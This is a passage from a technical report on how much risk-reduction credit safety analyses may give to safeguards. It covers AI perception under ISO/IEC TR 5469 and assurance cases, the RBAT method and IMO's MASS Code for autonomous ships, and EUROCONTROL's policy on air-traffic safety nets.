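The record is also incomplete when people are aboard, because if a watchkeeper takes over early, nobody learns whether the function would have handled the encounter. Developers can let the function run in the background during such encounters and compare its decisions with the watchkeeper's. This tests detection and choice of course in real traffic, but it cannot show how the other vessel would have reacted if the ship had followed the function's course.

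### Evidence from the development process

Process evidence includes reviews, change control, independent checks and, for learned components, the care taken over the data. It is the only evidence available before the system exists. TR 5469 sets out four questions about the data. Do the data cover every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis? Do they include the reasonable variations of each scenario? Are there enough examples, and are they varied enough? Do the model's results stay stable when an input changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant?

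Such questions can expose problems that an overall accuracy figure hides. If only 100 of the 100,000 harbour images in a test set contain a kayak, a detector that misses every kayak but makes no other mistake is 99.9 per cent accurate. The relevant figure for the evasive manoeuvre is the detector's success rate on kayaks, which is zero.

A good process makes faults less likely, but nobody knows by how much. It can give the assessor in the Bayesian example a reason to start at 90 per cent rather than 50, or to trust the trial record, but it cannot by itself establish that p is 0.01.

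### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

No single source covers all five parts of the claim, so someone has to explain how the sources fit together, which an assurance case does in writing. Bloomfield and colleagues, who prepared templates for autonomous systems at the safety consultancy Adelard, build their assurance cases from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that the manoeuvre prevents at least 99 per cent of collisions in one named harbour. Arguments divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support or refute. A side claim justifies each division, for instance by explaining why success on a database of harbour images implies success in the harbour.

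The templates also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log from a trial in which the camera missed a kayak. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim. For example, if all the trials took place in summer, they don't support the claim for winter, although it may still be true then. Developers have to answer each defeater with further evidence or narrow the claim, in this example to summer operation.

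The best-known guidance for this work is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), which covers the learned component. It has six stages: the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. On the ship, the requirement that the manoeuvre avoid kayaks becomes a requirement on the camera software, such as detecting a kayak far enough away for the ship to turn. The data and the tests then have to cover that distance. A companion guide from York, SACE, applies the same approach to the whole system and begins with its operating context, because the required distance depends on speed, traffic and the ship's turning circle.

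The credit figure claimed in an assurance case has to come from a trial or a calculation, and the rest of the case is there to justify applying that figure to the ship in service. Bloomfield and colleagues describe combining confidence from different sources as a research topic, and they expect that the judgement will often remain qualitative.

### Why tables of techniques fit learned components badly

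For conventional software, IEC 61508 instead provides tables showing which techniques it recommends for each development step at each SIL. Developers who follow the tables for SIL 2 may claim that their software is suitable for a SIL 2 function. The tables are based on decades of experience with programs that people write line by line from a specification.

A learned model has no such specification. Its developers choose training data and a measure of error instead of writing down what the software should do in each case. Testers of ordinary programs can check that every requirement has a test and that the tests exercise every branch of the code. A neural network runs the same arithmetic for every image, so exercising all of it shows almost nothing. A reviewer also cannot find the mistake about kayaks by reading the weights.

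In ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, Adler and Klaes examined and rejected the idea of writing new tables for machine learning. New techniques for SIL 2 would have to be as effective as the old ones, but the standard does not state how effective those are. Its failure probabilities cover only random hardware faults, so nobody can check whether a table for neural networks achieves the same result. Even if the standard did state a figure for each SIL, typical error rates of learned classifiers would exceed the stricter figures.

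One proposed generic assurance case first requires the developer to show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and that plausibility checks and other parts of the design limit the consequences when the model is wrong. For each remaining model, the developer then has to show that the probability of critical failures is as low as reasonably practicable and that it meets a stated target. Evidence for the first claim comes mainly from how the developer built and analysed the model. Evidence for the second comes from tests and operation, so a project cannot substitute diligent development for a measured failure rate.

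The structure also lets suppliers pass on their assumptions. A supplier might guarantee that an infrared camera detects workers if their clothing lets enough body heat through. The machine builder must either ensure that the clothing does so or restrict what people wear on site. For the ship, a supplier's guarantee about detecting vessels might depend on a minimum radar reflection, which a wooden boat may not give.

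Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal with manufacturers, accident insurers and standards experts, who raised serious objections. Two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, and suppliers may not want to reveal enough of their designs for others to examine the argument. Few people know both safety engineering and machine learning well. Working through a checklist is also quicker than examining an argument. The project recommended places to try the approach on real machines, public support for standards work, and closer cooperation between safety engineers and machine learning specialists. These measures don't settle how to make auditors agree, but a checklist that made verdicts consistent would hardly be an improvement if it assessed the wrong question.

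### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 sorts AI by how well developers can assure it and by its role in relation to the safety function, but it does not assign credit either.

A component belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it under existing safety standards, as with a simple formula whose parameters engineers set by hand. In Class II, the existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no such methods are known. One product can contain components from several classes. For example, the program library that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

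The role has six usage levels. The examples from the ship are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | Camera network that triggers the evasive manoeuvre |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Network that diagnoses a deteriorating radar |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that generates the rules for choosing a course |
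| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | Tool that helps develop an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Route planner that avoids crowded waters |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Cargo planner on an isolated computer |

For Class II at levels A1 to C, the developer must assemble suitable requirements from existing standards and the additional methods. For Class III, the report offers no way to reduce risk sufficiently except at level D, where separation keeps the AI from affecting safety. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue learning in service.

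Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure would not make the total risk unacceptable. If the ship meets its risk limit with the thruster shutdown and a low speed limit, the designers can add an evasive manoeuvre at this level. The manoeuvre makes the ship safer, but the analyst takes no credit for it. If the analyst uses it to justify a higher speed, its failure could make the total risk unacceptable, and the same software moves to level A1. The evidence required therefore depends partly on whether the manoeuvre is used to relax the speed limit.

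*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of the report's account of how AI subsystems fit into a safety architecture, is more sceptical about progress so far. Its abstract describes the verification of machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question. Placing a detector in Class II implies that suitable methods exist, but the developer of a detector for use at sea still has to prove that they do.

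### The draft successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

A technical report can only inform, so ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. According to BSI, a joint group with members from the ISO/IEC committee for AI and the IEC committee for functional safety is developing it. The specification has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, lists the first as requirements for use with existing safety standards, and DIN lists the second as guidance. The third contains examples.

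All three cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools for developing safety functions. An evasive manoeuvre that uses learned perception is an example of the first category, and a conventional monitor that cuts the thrusters is an example of the second.

The series was still a draft in mid-2026. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. MassRobotics still warned that the content might change in *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, its notice for a webinar on 30 June. The consultancy exida, which certifies safety equipment, acknowledges that the path to AI in safety systems has been longer than expected, and asks whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones have yet to be discovered. Until the specification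 is published, a project cannot claim credit by citing compliance with it.

One dispute in the drafting concerns modest credit, meaning risk reduction below SIL 1. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described it on a mailing list. His *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) reports that some people want only light rules at this level. Kindermann is wary of developers who feed data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, and would ask them for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. Today an engineer would have to explain why a safety function used AI, but he expects that engineers may one day have to explain why it did not, if AI would have prevented the accident.

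Lenient requirements are easier to justify for the trial than for the process around it. Demonstrating a risk reduction factor of 10 takes only 29 demands without a failure, which is feasible for a small developer. But without version control, nobody can tell which version of the software was tested.

### Numbers for learned perception

A planned international standard for AI safety in cars would set a numerical requirement. The Chinese broadcaster CRI reported the project's approval in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Chinese and American experts jointly lead the project. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gives a maximum of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving and wants to divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

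That figure is a target, and it is lenient by machine safety standards. It equals the highest failure rate allowed for PL a, the least demanding performance level, and is ten times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. But both scales count only dangerous failures of a safety function, and a driving failure may not be dangerous if another safeguard catches it. Demonstrating that a complete vehicle meets the target takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. If ten subsystems share the allowance equally, each needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, so developers may find it easier to demonstrate the target for the whole vehicle than to demonstrate each subsystem's share.

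Error rates per image are more common than failure rates per hour, and converting one to the other is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a ship's camera software misses a boat in about one image in ten, and that the camera takes 20 images during an approach. If the misses were independent, the software would miss the boat in all 20 images once in 10²⁰ approaches. Now suppose instead that 5 per cent of boats are of a type that the software never recognises, and that it misses the others in 5 per cent of images. The average error rate per image is still about one in ten, but the software now misses about one boat in 20 in every image. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about 0.05, and a faster camera would not reduce it. To support credit, a perception study has to count failures per encounter and report them separately for different types of object and conditions.

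### When to withdraw credit in service

The evidence describes performance under the trial's conditions, but operating conditions change. If the share of dangerous encounters in fog rises from 5 to 20 per cent on a new route, the failure probability of the manoeuvre that fails half the time in fog and never in clear weather rises from 0.025 to 0.1, even with the same software. A new type of small craft in the harbour, a higher operating speed or a replacement camera can have the same effect. Engineers use the term drift for a gradual departure from the training conditions that happens without a deliberate change.

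Waiting for failures is a slow way to detect drift. If drift raises the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05, a ship that has one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours will run for an average of 20,000 hours, more than two years, before its first failure. Adler and Klaes therefore recommend attaching safety performance indicators to individual claims and assumptions in the assurance case. For the ship, these could include the distance at which the camera first detects a vessel, how often camera and radar disagree, and the share of encounters in fog. Ordinary traffic provides data on all of them every day. If the assumed detection distance is 500 metres and the average has fallen to 400, the operator can act before a dangerous encounter occurs.

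A near miss counts as a failure if the function did not work and the other vessel escaped by luck. If the ship succeeds 299 times and then fails to detect a kayak, whose paddler gets out of the way, it has one failure in 300 demands. That evidence supports a failure probability of about 0.016 at 95 per cent confidence, so the credit falls from 100 to about 63. Another 173 successes would restore the credit to 100, provided the software stays the same.

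That calculation assumes the failure was random. If the investigation finds that the software cannot detect kayaks against a low sun, the analyst should withdraw all credit for it in that condition. Retraining may fix the problem, but it also changes the function that produced the earlier record. In the meantime, the operator needs another way to keep the risk within its limit, such as a lower speed when the sun is low or a person watching from shore.

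## Ships: raising the assumed performance by argument

Long before anyone can test a ship in 299 encounters, its designers have to decide how many sensors, backup controllers and remote operators it needs. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a method for this stage, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). Every safeguard starts with the same small credit, and the designers may then argue for more. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned RBAT to help national authorities judge preliminary designs. There were no specific rules for autonomous ships, and each flag state, the country that registers a ship, could interpret the general rules differently.

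### Five tests and no partial credit

In RBAT, a mitigation measure is a safeguard that acts after the ship has entered an unsafe condition, such as failing to slow down. It must pass four tests, and a fifth if a person is involved.

| Test | What the analysts must be confident of |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The measure, as designed and used, keeps the unsafe condition from ending in a loss |
| Integrity | It is available, in good condition and dependable in the expected circumstances |
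| Robustness | It still works after the unsafe condition has arisen, despite any disturbance or damage |
| Independence | It does not rely on whatever failed first, or on another credited measure |
| Human involvement | Anyone who has to act can notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out |

A measure gets credit if the analysts feel confident that it passes every test for every cause they have identified. Otherwise it gets none, and they record the reason so that the designers can return to it later. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend being strict at the start, because a measure that loses its credit late in the project may leave an unacceptable risk.

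None of the tests has a numerical threshold, so an evasive manoeuvre that succeeds in 90 encounters out of 100 receives the same credit as one that succeeds in 99 if the analysts judge both to be effective. A more capable function can still receive credit in more scenarios, because the analysts assess different phases of the voyage separately. For example, a thruster shutdown may qualify in open water but fail the functionality test near rocks, while holding position may qualify in both places.

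To test independence, analysts look for four kinds of link:

- **Shared components.** Reversing the thrusters does not help if the thruster control has failed. Several different sensors may count as only one measure if they all feed the same controller.
- **Shared surroundings.** A fire, a flood or a loss of cooling in the control room can disable two systems that have no parts in common.
- **Connections.** Two systems may need the same power management. A protective device may also reduce a machine's output to prevent damage at the moment when an emergency manoeuvre needs full power.
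- **Shared requirements or design.** Two satellite positioning receivers from different makers may react to an unexpected signal in the same way, because their specifications are so similar.

The remedy for similar specifications is functional diversity, which means solving the same problem in different ways. For example, a ship can check its satellite position against inertial navigation, which calculates position from the ship's own movements. Implementing one specification on two types of processor can catch coding and hardware faults, but not a mistake in the specification.

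Each measure must also be able to handle the original event, assuming that earlier measures had no effect. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a drive-off, in which the thrusters push a vessel away from the position its computer should be holding. If taking manual control does not work, the next measure must be able to handle a vessel that is still driving off.

When a measure needs a person, the credit also depends on staffing. An operator ashore may watch the ship continuously (active supervision in RBAT) or respond only to alarms (passive supervision). Passive supervision may lower the grade by one level in many scenarios, because some faults raise no alarm. If one operator is responsible for two ships that enter port at the same time, measures that require continuous watching may no longer qualify on either ship. To avoid this, the company can stagger the arrivals, or the designers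 can make sure that no measure needs more than a response to an alarm.

### One level for each independent measure

The qualifying measures determine a grade for the whole set of safeguards. Grading starts with the control system's own fault detection, isolation and recovery, which includes switching off a faulty unit or changing over to a spare. On its own, this is graded Moderate at most.

| Independent measures that qualify | Grade with built-in fault handling | Grade without it |
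|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | Low |
| One | Medium | Moderate |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Very high | High |
| Four or more | Extremely high | Very high |

Built-in fault handling gets so little credit because one software flaw can both cause a fault and disable the code that should detect it. For example, unexpected input may make a program overwrite part of the memory that its checks use, or one task may take so much processor time that the checks run too late. Critical control systems on ships are already expected to have a spare controller. A system without one is graded only Low for faults that arise inside it.

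The rule of one level per measure comes from IEC 61511's cap on credit for ordinary control systems. An evasive manoeuvre and a thruster shutdown each add one level if they qualify, although one has a far greater effect than the other.

The grade also depends on how finely the analysts divide the ship's functions. If they treat manoeuvring as a single function, all its internal checks count as built-in fault handling. If they break it down and find that physically separate controllers check one another, some of those checks count as independent measures and raise the grade. The finer breakdown may well be more accurate, but it can raise the grade without any change to the ship, so a reviewer should check that it reflects real separation rather than new labels for the same parts.

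### Why a supervisor may have to be as advanced as the system it watches

A measure can work only if a person or another system detects the unsafe condition. The person or software with this task is called the supervisor. RBAT lists five ways to detect a problem, but only some of them can support a separate measure.

| How the supervisor learns of the problem | Can it support an independent measure? |
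|---|---|
| An alarm from the system that failed | No, this counts as built-in fault handling |
| An alarm from another supervisor | Only if that supervisor uses one of the three methods below |
| Analysis of the data that the system sends | Yes, but some wrong data look normal |
| Comparison of data from different systems | Yes, if the systems are independent enough |
| Independent observation of what the ship is doing | Yes, if the observer does not depend on the failed system |

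A thruster controller can detect navigation commands that are missing, late, corrupted or out of sequence. But a command to turn 20 degrees to port may arrive on time, in the right format and within the normal range, and still put the ship on a collision course with a ferry. To detect this error, a supervisor has to locate the ferry, predict its path and assess whether the turn is safe, which is most of what the navigation system does.

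According to Kvinnesland and colleagues, a supervisor as advanced as the navigation system must also work differently from it, since a copy would make the same mistake. The alternative is to use another system that is equally advanced and works differently, as when satellite and inertial navigation check each other.

The emergency shutdown system of a process plant can be much simpler because a pressure limit defines the danger. No single measurement defines the danger of a collision, since another vessel 300 metres away may be passing safely or about to hit the ship.

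Monitoring the ship's motion is the closest equivalent to the plant's pressure sensor. It can show that the ship is not moving as commanded, whatever the cause, but it may not identify the part that failed. If the supervisor then orders the ship to hold position, the ship may need the same faulty thrusters to do so.

### The voyage plan: three measures proposed, two credited

In one worked example, the ship has no valid voyage plan, so it could choose an arbitrary course and run aground. The built-in fault handling relies on the plan's format, which lets the navigation system recognise an invalid plan and hold position. The designers propose three further measures.

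| Measure | How it detects the danger | What happens next | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic avoidance | A grounding and collision avoidance system | The navigation system steers clear or holds position | One level |
| Operator's watch | A remote operator looks at the camera feed, radar and electronic chart | The operator makes the ship steer clear or hold position | One level |
| Chart alarm | The electronic chart system warns of a grounding | The operator responds, or the navigation system holds position if the operator does not react in time | None |

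The chart alarm gets no credit because one cause might disable both the alarm and the automatic avoidance. Kvinnesland and colleagues call for a detailed analysis of such causes, covering the positioning system, the digital chart and the echo sounder. For example, if the positioning system places the ship half a mile from its true position, both measures may indicate deep water where there are rocks. The alarm would still help with some other causes, but a measure must work for every cause in the scenario to get credit.

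Built-in fault handling and two measures give a grade of High, and the predicted risk is Medium. Counting the chart alarm as well would have raised the grade to Very high. The designers can still install the alarm and claim credit for it later if the analysis rules out a common cause. The project therefore records the analysis as an "action", the label for a possible improvement that nobody has credited yet. The label "assumption" is for something that the grade already relies on.

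Under RBAT's counting rules, a software supervisor may normally contribute to only one credited item in a scenario, but in this example the navigation system contributes to both the format check and the automatic avoidance. RBAT allows an exception if the ship uses the measure so often that its condition is known, and if the two detection methods are independent. Ships steer and hold position routinely, and a format check has little in common with a collision avoidance system, so the double role seems defensible. However, Kvinnesland and colleagues say that such a claim needs to be substantiated, and the example does not show this step.

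### Fallback states that nobody triggers

The same ship has other ways to get out of trouble. Its fallback chain has eight steps:

1. The navigation system makes an evasive manoeuvre.
2. The navigation system holds position.
3. The operator sets the heading and speed, and the navigation system follows them.
4. The operator orders the ship to hold position.
5. The thrusters idle while the ship waits for the operator.
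6. The operator steers with a joystick through a backup controller on board.
7. The operator controls each thruster directly through a second backup controller.
8. The operator shuts the thrusters down and prepares to anchor the ship or have it towed.

In the voyage-plan example, the backup controls and the emergency shutdown receive no credit because the ship is fully controllable, but nobody may realise it is heading for the rocks. If no person or system notices, the joystick and the shutdown go unused. If the operator notices in time, steering clear or holding position is enough. The number of credited measures therefore cannot exceed the number of independent supervisors able to detect the danger, or the number of different ways to detect it. An operator may contribute to several measures only if each relies on a different source of detection.

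When a ship loses all information about its position, by contrast, the failure is easy to detect because it shows up in many ways. The analysts therefore check whether its cause could also disable the later steps in the chain, which do not fully depend on position data. A network storm, in which a flood of messages blocks the ship's data network, could do so.

This rule matters when the unmanned cargo ship's normal navigation has not reacted to another vessel. If one tracking system triggers both the evasive manoeuvre and the thruster shutdown, they get credit for one level in total. A more dependable relay for the shutdown would not change that. The shutdown would get credit for a second level only if it had its own means of detecting the vessel, such as a separate short-range sensor.

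### Arguments for more credit

RBAT lets analysts depart from the standard scheme if they can justify it. If the initiating event is unrelated to software control, they may argue that it is rarer than the scheme presumes and that the ship therefore needs fewer measures. The other departures concern the performance of the control functions and safeguards.

A single measure may count for more than one level. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of an emergency stop for machinery that demonstrably reaches PL d, which they would count as two levels. They do not explain the figure, but it fits the cap behind the standard rule. If one level stands for a risk reduction factor of 10, two levels stand for 100, which is the bottom of the SIL 2 band, and PL d covers the same range of dangerous failure rates as SIL 2.

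If the cargo ship's thruster shutdown were credited with two levels in this way, it would raise the grade from Moderate to High by itself. An evasive manoeuvre and an ordinary shutdown would both have to qualify to achieve the same grade. The shutdown must still pass the functionality test, so even a PL d shutdown receives no credit if the ship's momentum then carries it aground.

Designers cannot claim the second level for the evasive manoeuvre as directly. Its electronics might also reach PL d, but a performance level does not show that the ship turned the right way. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest an assurance case or something similar for critical control functions that perform better than the standard scheme assumes. They expect this may take more advanced risk analysis, carefully selected components and a stricter development process than shipping has traditionally used. Designers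 therefore have to construct the argument for the manoeuvre themselves instead of following an existing standard to a known result, as they can for a stop.

Kvinnesland and colleagues place the question of how much evidence that argument needs outside the scope of RBAT, and leave each user to find out what will satisfy the approving authority. A run of 299 representative encounters without a failure would support a risk reduction factor of 100. If one level stands for a factor of 10, crediting the manoeuvre with two levels would be as justified as crediting the PL d stop with two. But the factor of 10 per level is only inferred from the example of the stop, and an authority could reject it.

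The remaining route is for functions that the ship also uses often in normal operation, such as holding position. Analysts may treat such a function as high-demand and estimate how often it will be out of order when the ship needs it:

failed demands per year = demands per year × hours out of order per year / 8,760

Suppose a ship needs to hold position in an emergency four times a year, and the function that does this is out of order for five hours a year. It would then fail on 4 × 5 / 8,760 = 0.0023 demands a year, or about one every 440 years. With the usual risk reduction factor of 10, the analyst would have to assume 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 failed demands a year. On the conventional risk matrix that RBAT supplies, an accident that could kill one person is a high risk at 0.4 a year and a medium risk at 0.0023.

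The calculation is sound only if outages and emergencies are unrelated. A strong current can both push the ship towards the rocks and overpower the thrusters that should hold it in place. Kvinnesland and colleagues ask for conservative estimates of both the unsafe condition and the failure, but making each estimate conservative does not remove the link between the two.

The same argument might apply to an evasive manoeuvre if the ship uses the same software to pass other traffic every day. Records of that daily use would show that the software runs and the thrusters respond, but they would provide much less evidence of how well the ship would perform a late turn in a crowded harbour.

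### Trials of the method and its limits

DNV tested an earlier version of RBAT on three designs for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), according to EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022). The designs were a fleet of three uncrewed cargo vessels for short sea routes, a fleet of ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and a fleet of three larger ferries that kept a crew on the bridge but had remotely controlled machinery and software to support navigation decisions. DNV's own specialists worked through the designs in workshops.

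They found that the method could identify the main problems of such ships but needed changes to distinguish the risk levels of different scenarios more accurately. Much of the later effort went into judging independence. The matrix in the 2022 version used only severity and the strength of the safeguards, and DNV later added exposure.

*RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) reports that assessing the safeguards was the hardest part of the process, both in the tests and in real projects. DNV responded with much more guidance on this step, including the five detection methods and the rules for navigation problems. It also added the option for functions in frequent use.

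The workshops are reasonable evidence that specialists can use the method and that it leads them to ask the right questions. They cannot show that ships graded High have fewer accidents than ships graded Medium, because all three designs existed only on paper. DNV also developed the method its staff were testing. The yes-or-no verdicts depend on judgement. Another team might disagree about whether two measures share a cause, and that one disagreement would change the grade by a full level.

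Kvinnesland and colleagues acknowledge other limits besides the reliance on early assumptions. RBAT does not directly cover an incident on one ship that draws an operator's attention away from another, so analysts have to judge this separately. Many scenarios also end with a medium risk because a ship has a limited number of independent measures. The analysts then make a further judgement by comparing the scenario with the same event on a ship with a normal crew, and the risk may be acceptable if the two are equivalent.

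### The case that Europe made to the International Maritime Organization

In early 2023, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, was writing a code for autonomous ships, and the European Union drafted a proposal to include RBAT in it. The draft, the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023), argues that the usual definition of risk as probability times consequence is difficult to apply because too few statistics exist and software can fail under more combinations of conditions than anyone can test.

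The Commission lists four ways to manage such failures: independent protection systems, operating restrictions, alternative means of control, and high-integrity control functions. It sets aside the last, arguing that complying with standards such as IEC 61508 could be extremely cumbersome and might require components that the maritime industry cannot obtain. The proposal therefore relies on layers of protection.

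This preference for layers makes extra credit hard to get, because the clearest example of a measure worth two levels is a stop built to ISO 13849, the kind of standard the Commission considered too demanding for shipping. A simple stop is small enough that a shipbuilder might meet the standard anyway, but an entire navigation system would take much more work.

DNV has a separate class guideline, DNV-CG-0264, for autonomous and remotely operated vessels that seek its approval. Kvinnesland and colleagues take their definition of a fallback state from the December 2024 edition. According to Hoem and Kvinnesland, the guideline requires evaluating whether the fallback functions, fallback states and other safeguards are sufficient. The Norwegian Maritime Authority has a similar requirement. RBAT is one way to do this evaluation, and its grades can form part of the argument.

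### What the international code requires

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which IMO adopted in May 2026, applies to cargo ships and aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It calls for a risk assessment that covers random, systematic and systemic failures, as well as foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, and the number of layers should be proportional to the risk.

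RBAT appears in a footnote to the chapter on risk assessment, alongside IEC 61508 and other references. Designers may use it or another suitable method. The chapter contains no scale of grades and no fixed credit for any safeguard. The party seeking approval must justify the format of the results and agree it with the flag state's administration. Two countries could therefore give the same evasive manoeuvre different credit.

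The code also describes a fallback state as an additional layer of protection. Under RBAT's counting rules, it counts as one only if something independent detects the need for it. The code says an autonomous system should detect whether it is operating within its own design limits, but a navigation system that has missed a kayak has no indication that it is outside those limits. An analyst who counted each fallback state as a layer would give the ship in the voyage-plan example far more credit than Kvinnesland and colleagues do.

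The code goes further than RBAT on evidence. Tests, simulations and other checks should verify, under an agreed plan, that the safeguards in the risk assessment are effective. Fallback responses have to be testable, and fallback states must be shown to keep the situation from getting worse. The grades that designers argued for at the concept stage therefore still need to be checked before final approval. During its trials, a ship may operate on a provisional certificate, with extra layers of protection for the system under test.

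Later changes can reopen the assessment. If a remote centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the administration may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. The change could also remove RBAT credit for measures that need an operator's continuous attention.

As of early December 2026, the code is voluntary. It took effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). A phase of collecting experience is meant to follow, but IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that the working group ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for it. The committee deferred the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository to its next session, in December 2026. If the template includes how often each safeguard had to act and how often it failed, the reports could eventually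 replace some of the judgement behind the grades.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adopting a mandatory code and 1 January 2032 as the date it enters into force. Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience phase is complete, so the rules may become binding before the data from that phase are available.

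## Aviation: from no credit to measured credit

In RBAT, a collision warning that passes every test raises the ship's grade by one level. European air traffic control began with a stricter rule: in 2003, the Safety Regulation Commission of EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management in Europe, decided that such warnings should receive no credit. Later drone rules credit a collision avoidance system according to the share of collisions it prevents.

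### Warnings on the ground and in the cockpit

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set minimum distance apart. Short-term conflict alert is software at the control centre that projects aircraft tracks a minute or two ahead and warns the controller if two aircraft are about to come too close. It is a ground-based safety net, which EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) defines as a function whose sole purpose is to monitor operations and give timely alerts of an increased risk to flight safety.

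Airliners carry their own safety net, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It uses signals from other aircraft's transponders, radio devices that report altitude, to estimate the time to the closest approach. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) explains that TCAS first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the situation gets worse, it instructs them to climb or descend, and they must comply.

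Short-term conflict alert warns the controller, and it prevents a collision only if the controller notices the warning, chooses a suitable instruction and radios it in time, and the pilots then follow it. An analyst therefore cannot measure its effectiveness by testing the software alone.

### The policy of 2003 and its reasons

Regulators set a target level of safety, which is the highest accident rate they will accept from air traffic management. *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk* (Brooker, 2004) describes the 2003 policy, under which risk assessments had to show that the system met this target without counting safety nets. A provider could install a safety net such as short-term conflict alert, but had to calculate risk as if it did not exist.

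One reason is that EUROCONTROL's requirement for risk assessment covers the parts of the system over which the provider has managerial control. TCAS belongs to the airlines, so a provider cannot maintain it or decide which aircraft carry it. But this reason does not apply to short-term conflict alert, which runs on the provider's own computers.

The other reasons appear in the commission's later guidance. Safety nets work poorly in some conflict geometries. An alert can lead to an abrupt manoeuvre that endangers people on board. The nets also share data with the rest of the system, so a fault can affect both. In a 2010 near collision in an airway over southern France, a transponder provided inadequate altitude data, and the same circumstances disabled both the airborne safety net, TCAS, and the ground-based one, short-term conflict alert.

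The commission worried mainly about risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave less cautiously when they feel better protected. EUROCONTROL warns that controllers may unconsciously rely on an alert, especially in heavy traffic, and stop making sure that aircraft would stay apart without it. Providers under pressure to handle more flights may also use the alert to increase capacity.

EUROCONTROL still wanted providers to have the nets' alerts, but without taking credit for them. A 2003 conference paper published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists EUROCONTROL's plans for the nets, including a safety case for introducing them systematically and rules for operating with and without them.

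### Brooker's case against the policy

Peter Brooker of Cranfield University argued that the policy was invalid because it did not follow from the target level of safety and hazard analysis on which air traffic management is based. He also called it a bad policy because it would tend to slow safety improvements. He wanted hazard analyses and safety audits to include the full effect of safety nets in reducing deaths from mid-air collisions.

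A hypothetical example shows why the objection is persuasive. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 100 million flight hours. Without the alert there would be three, and the alert prevents 75 per cent of them, leaving 0.75. Passengers are already protected to the target level, but under the 2003 policy the provider has missed the target by a factor of three.

The provider now has money for one improvement. A better alert would prevent 90 per cent of the collisions that would happen without an alert, reducing the final rate from 0.75 to 0.3. A new planning tool would reduce the rate before the alert from 3 to 2.7, and the final rate to about 0.68. The better alert would save six times as many lives if every collision is equally deadly, but only the planning tool would reduce the rate before the alert, which is the figure the regulator checks.

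In the same example, if controllers become less careful because they have an alert, as the commission worried, the rate before the alert rises. An increase from 3 to 4 uses up the margin, since a quarter of 4 is 1, which is the target. An increase to 6 leaves 1.5 collisions, which misses the target even though the alert works exactly as assumed. Without credit, the provider would have had to bring the rate before the alert down to 1, and that rate could then quadruple before the actual number of collisions exceeded the target.

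But controllers hear the same alert whether or not an analyst has credited it, so if the alert makes them less careful, withholding credit does not prevent that. Credit mainly affects managers' decisions, because a provider that may count the alert can plan for more traffic and still meet the target. The policy therefore addressed the pressure for capacity more directly than controllers' psychology.

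EUROCONTROL supports its concern with general research on risk compensation, including work on road users and sport, but does not give a measured effect for controllers. Measuring that effect would mean comparing how often aircraft lose their required separation before and after a control centre introduces the alert, adjusted for changes in traffic. The case for zero credit would be weak if the rate did not rise, and even if it did, the analyst could still use Brooker's approach by including the increase in the calculation. Brooker has the better argument about what a hazard analysis should count, but the commission was right that nobody should assume the alert leaves everything else unchanged.

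### The 2010 policy and its unresolved tension

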